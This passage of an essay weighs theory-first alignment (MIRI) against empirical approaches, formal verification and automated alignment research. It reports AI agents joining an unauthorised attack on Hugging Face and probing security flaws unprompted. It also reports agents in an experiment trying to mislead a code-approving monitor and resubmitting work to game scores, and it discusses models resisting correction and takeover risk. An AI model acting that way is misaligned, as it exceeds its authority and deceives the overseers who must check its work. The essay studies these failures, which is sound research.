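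These results are useful because anyone can check them and they rule out some attractive ideas before anyone relies on them. But they apply to an agent that calculates expected points and chooses the highest total. Nobody writes such a calculation into a language model, and we can't learn from the mathematics how closely a trained model will resemble such an agent.

### Will powerful systems have dangerous goals?

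Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, attacked the argument in 2010, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. In "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", he accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but objected that developers choose a design and then teach it. He expected a good theory of AGI ethics to come from experiments with early systems.

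Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2012 that an advanced AI could be a tool that doesn't pursue goals in the world. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A person would look at the AI's answer and decide what to do.

Karnofsky was right that such tools are possible, but companies now also sell agents that act with little supervision, because checking every step is slow and customers want the work done. Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI.

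Goertzel's objection has held up better, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then on human judgements of their answers, so the models are far from random. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why an AI punished for stealing would merely hide its wish to steal, when most children come to accept that stealing is wrong. He wondered whether evolution had prepared children to accept such lessons, and whether researchers could find out what makes the difference. Yudkowsky thought several things would go wrong at once.

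The best reply on MIRI's side is that understanding what somebody wanted is different from wanting it. Soares and Fallenstein compared AI with humans, who know that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction, and use contraceptives anyway. They also described an AI that learns about values from labelled examples of happy and suffering people. The simplest rule that fits the examples might be that people value human-shaped objects that look happy, and the AI might then build many smiling puppets.

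In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents refused to attack Hugging Face, calling the attack unethical, while others joined in. Training had evidently taught the agents something about right and wrong, but it didn't determine what they would do in a situation their trainers had not foreseen. This fits neither the view that AI systems will be indifferent to human values nor the hope that they will absorb those values as children do.

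### How large is the gap between weak and strong systems?

If each AI system is only a little more capable than the one before, developers can check whether their existing methods still work before relying on them again. OpenAI and Anthropic both base much of their approach on this idea. OpenAI describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and releases models gradually to learn from them. Anthropic argued in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) that many serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. It also described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment might be, and said that in the pessimistic one its job would be to collect evidence that the problem was unsolved and to raise the alarm.

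In the online discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reader of the agenda made the same objection. He doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the systems it was about existed, and said that having even a primitive prototype had helped his own thinking immensely.

People who want theory first reply that gradual progress doesn't remove the last step. The commenter on irrecoverable failure argued that moving smoothly from one side of the divide to the other still requires generalising across it. At some point a system will be able to prevent its own correction for the first time, and no earlier test can have shown how it behaves with that ability.

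That is true, but the steps before it can still be informative. A method that has kept working through ten increases in capability deserves more trust at the eleventh than an untried one. Time also matters. One commenter on *The problem*, MIRI's essay setting out its case, thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AGI would reduce the chance of a takeover by about a factor of three, but admitted that such estimates deserve little confidence.

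Developers may not get three years. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on a forum about AI risk, predicts that a new kind of AI will replace language models and go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Experience with language models would then help little. The essay calls this belief unusual, and so far the most capable systems have come from companies spending vast sums on methods that everyone can see.

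Critics also doubt that rocketry is the right comparison. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope thinks machine learning is more like raising children than like computer security, because a model in training is not an adversary trying to break the system. This was a fair description of most models when he wrote it, but it is less convincing after a summer in which agents in training and testing looked for security flaws without anyone asking them to attack real companies.

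### MIRI's record

Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined MIRI's programme in 2017. He took the danger seriously, but doubted that a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning would do much to make real systems safe. He thought developers might build advanced AI by machine learning without using such a description, and could perhaps teach it to reason in ways that people approve of. He also noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI's circle were convinced.

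In *Why AI Safety?*, MIRI said it hoped its mathematical work would inspire other researchers to develop more principled techniques, so that the first general reasoning machines would come from a more understandable family of designs. Instead, developers got their most capable systems by training ever larger neural networks, and the theorists' ideas had little influence on how they built them.

MIRI had partly hedged against this. In July 2016 it announced that it would give about half its time to a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. In the same announcement, *New paper* (2016), it promised news of a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty, the question of how confident to be about a mathematical statement that one has not yet had time to prove or disprove.

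The breakthrough was logical induction, published that September, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that no efficient strategy for betting against those probabilities can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The mathematics is impressive, and it is probably the clearest example of MIRI doing what it had set out to do. But the procedure is far too slow to run on problems of practical interest, and no developer uses it to make a model safe.

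In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time. It made policy and public communication its priorities and called for an international agreement to stop development of more powerful systems.

Judging theory as a whole by this result would be unfair, because in 2015 MIRI's research team had three members, while thousands of people were working on making AI more capable. MIRI also influenced the empirical researchers by helping to define the problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed using feedback from users to train a model of what they want, then training agents to satisfy that model. It lists MIRI's agenda among the work it builds on.

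MIRI's lack of success does not show that developers can do without a theory, but insisting on one first now means asking engineers to wait, probably for many years, for a theory that may never come. In 2014, people could still hope that a few good mathematicians would finish one before engineers built powerful systems.

### Proofs about a model of the world

A middle position requires developers to prove something about what a neural network can cause, without having to understand everything about the network. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, described it in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the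 specification if the world model is correct.

Consider a warehouse robot under the control of a neural network. The specification says that it must never run into a person standing still. The world model says that the robot moves at a speed $v$, takes $\tau$ seconds to react and can slow down by at least $b$ metres per second every second. It therefore needs a distance of

$$d = v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

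to stop. At 2 metres per second, with $\tau=0.5$ and $b=2$, this comes to 2 metres. The engineers can add a simple controller that takes over from the network and brakes as soon as anyone is 2 metres ahead. They can prove that this controller works, and the proof holds whatever the network wants to do, so they never need to know how the network makes its decisions.

The proof applies only if the description is accurate. On a wet floor $b$ might fall to 1, and the robot would then need 3 metres to stop. It would hit somebody even though the proof contained no mistake. The specification may also leave something out. This one does not rule out the robot knocking a shelf onto a person 5 metres away.

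Andrew Dickson made objections of this kind in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024). He argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that engineers can connect them to the physical world only through approximations. The threats that worry people most involve things like living cells and human societies. Nobody has an adequate model of these or could measure their starting conditions accurately enough. He did not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon. An AI that is good at mathematics may make proofs much easier to write, but it can't prove that a model of the world has left nothing out.

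Supporters can reply that a model need not be accurate if it is cautious, as in Russell's example of air traffic control. The engineers could assume that the warehouse floor is always wet and accept a slower robot. This works when they know which assumption is cautious. But nobody knows what the cautious assumption would be about how a chatbot might persuade its users to do something harmful.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop tools for this approach. The approach seems most promising for systems with a limited job and a well-understood setting, such as power grids or factory equipment. It could also protect people from general-purpose agents indirectly, if developers proved that the software containing those agents had no exploitable flaws. No frontier developer can offer such a guarantee for the overall behaviour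 of a general-purpose model.

### AI researchers working on alignment

The companies' main hope is that AI will speed up alignment research. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. That August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a broader test.

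Chen and colleagues, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, chose ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking, seeking power, making things up and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a method and submit its code to a monitor for approval, then train the model for about 30 minutes and see the result's score. The agents shared their findings and could continue for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

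Each fault had between three and five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}} .$$

They then combined the shares for a fault by taking their geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ shares, so that an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on each of three tests would score 0.5. One that achieved 90%, 60% and none of the possible improvement would have the same ordinary average but score 0.

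The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved the models' results on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, the models did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models largely kept their general abilities, though Chen and colleagues checked only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

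They also paid 28 people with experience of safety research to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that these people worked on. For deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one person working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

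Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the contest was unfair. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result suggests that agents can try far more ideas than people can, and that this works well when a test can quickly separate good ideas from bad ones.

One experiment bears on whether a weaker system can help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on an index of general ability). The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. With only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on a test covering the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet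 5 had tried more than 50 solutions against that test and kept the best, so the 65% is probably an overestimate.

This is good evidence for learning from real systems, because the models became less deceptive without a theory of ideal agents, and the improvements carried over to somewhat larger models. It is much weaker evidence about models far more capable than today's. The agents could work only on faults that people had already found and learned to measure, whereas the theory-first argument is mainly about faults that first appear in a stronger system. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare faults as a limit of their approach. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI believes such training produced the unauthorised cooperation behind the attack on Hugging Face.

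Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. None of the final methods came from a detected cheat. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three. The agents also worked in teams, and Anthropic's researchers have found in other work that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

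### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could mislead people even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe, and people hand over more of the research as the systems improve.

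They are less worried about tasks with a clear measure of success, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, than about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a much more capable model. If people train an AI on their approval of its research, it will learn to produce work that they approve of, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that people are worst at noticing.

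Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose that people think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a certain result is four times as likely if it is safe. Five independent results of this kind would raise the odds of safety to $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. If all five depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the odds are only 4 to 1. Anyone who treated them as independent would be far too confident, even if each study were sound. This is more likely to happen when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and may make the same mistakes.

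Errors could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging its successor correctly, and the chances were independent, there would be only about a 60% chance that the first ten judgements were all right. Soares and Fallenstein studied an idealised version of this handover in 2014. An agent that reasons by formal proof might trust a successor because it uses the same rules of proof. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that if the agent's rules let it conclude, for every statement, that the statement is true if the rules prove it, then the rules can prove anything, including falsehoods. Practical systems don't reason by formal proof, so this paradox may never apply to them, but they would still need to judge successors more capable than themselves.

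Scientists usually discover errors of judgement when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes a wrong judgement may be the release of a dangerous system. They see two main ways forward. One is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. The other is to train AI on tasks with checkable answers and rely on it to do equally careful work on the rest. This second approach requires a reliable way to predict how training on one kind of task affects behaviour on another, which would be a theory of alignment in a much narrower sense than MIRI's. Researchers can start testing such a theory on today's models by choosing questions whose answers they know and hiding those answers from the people who do the training.
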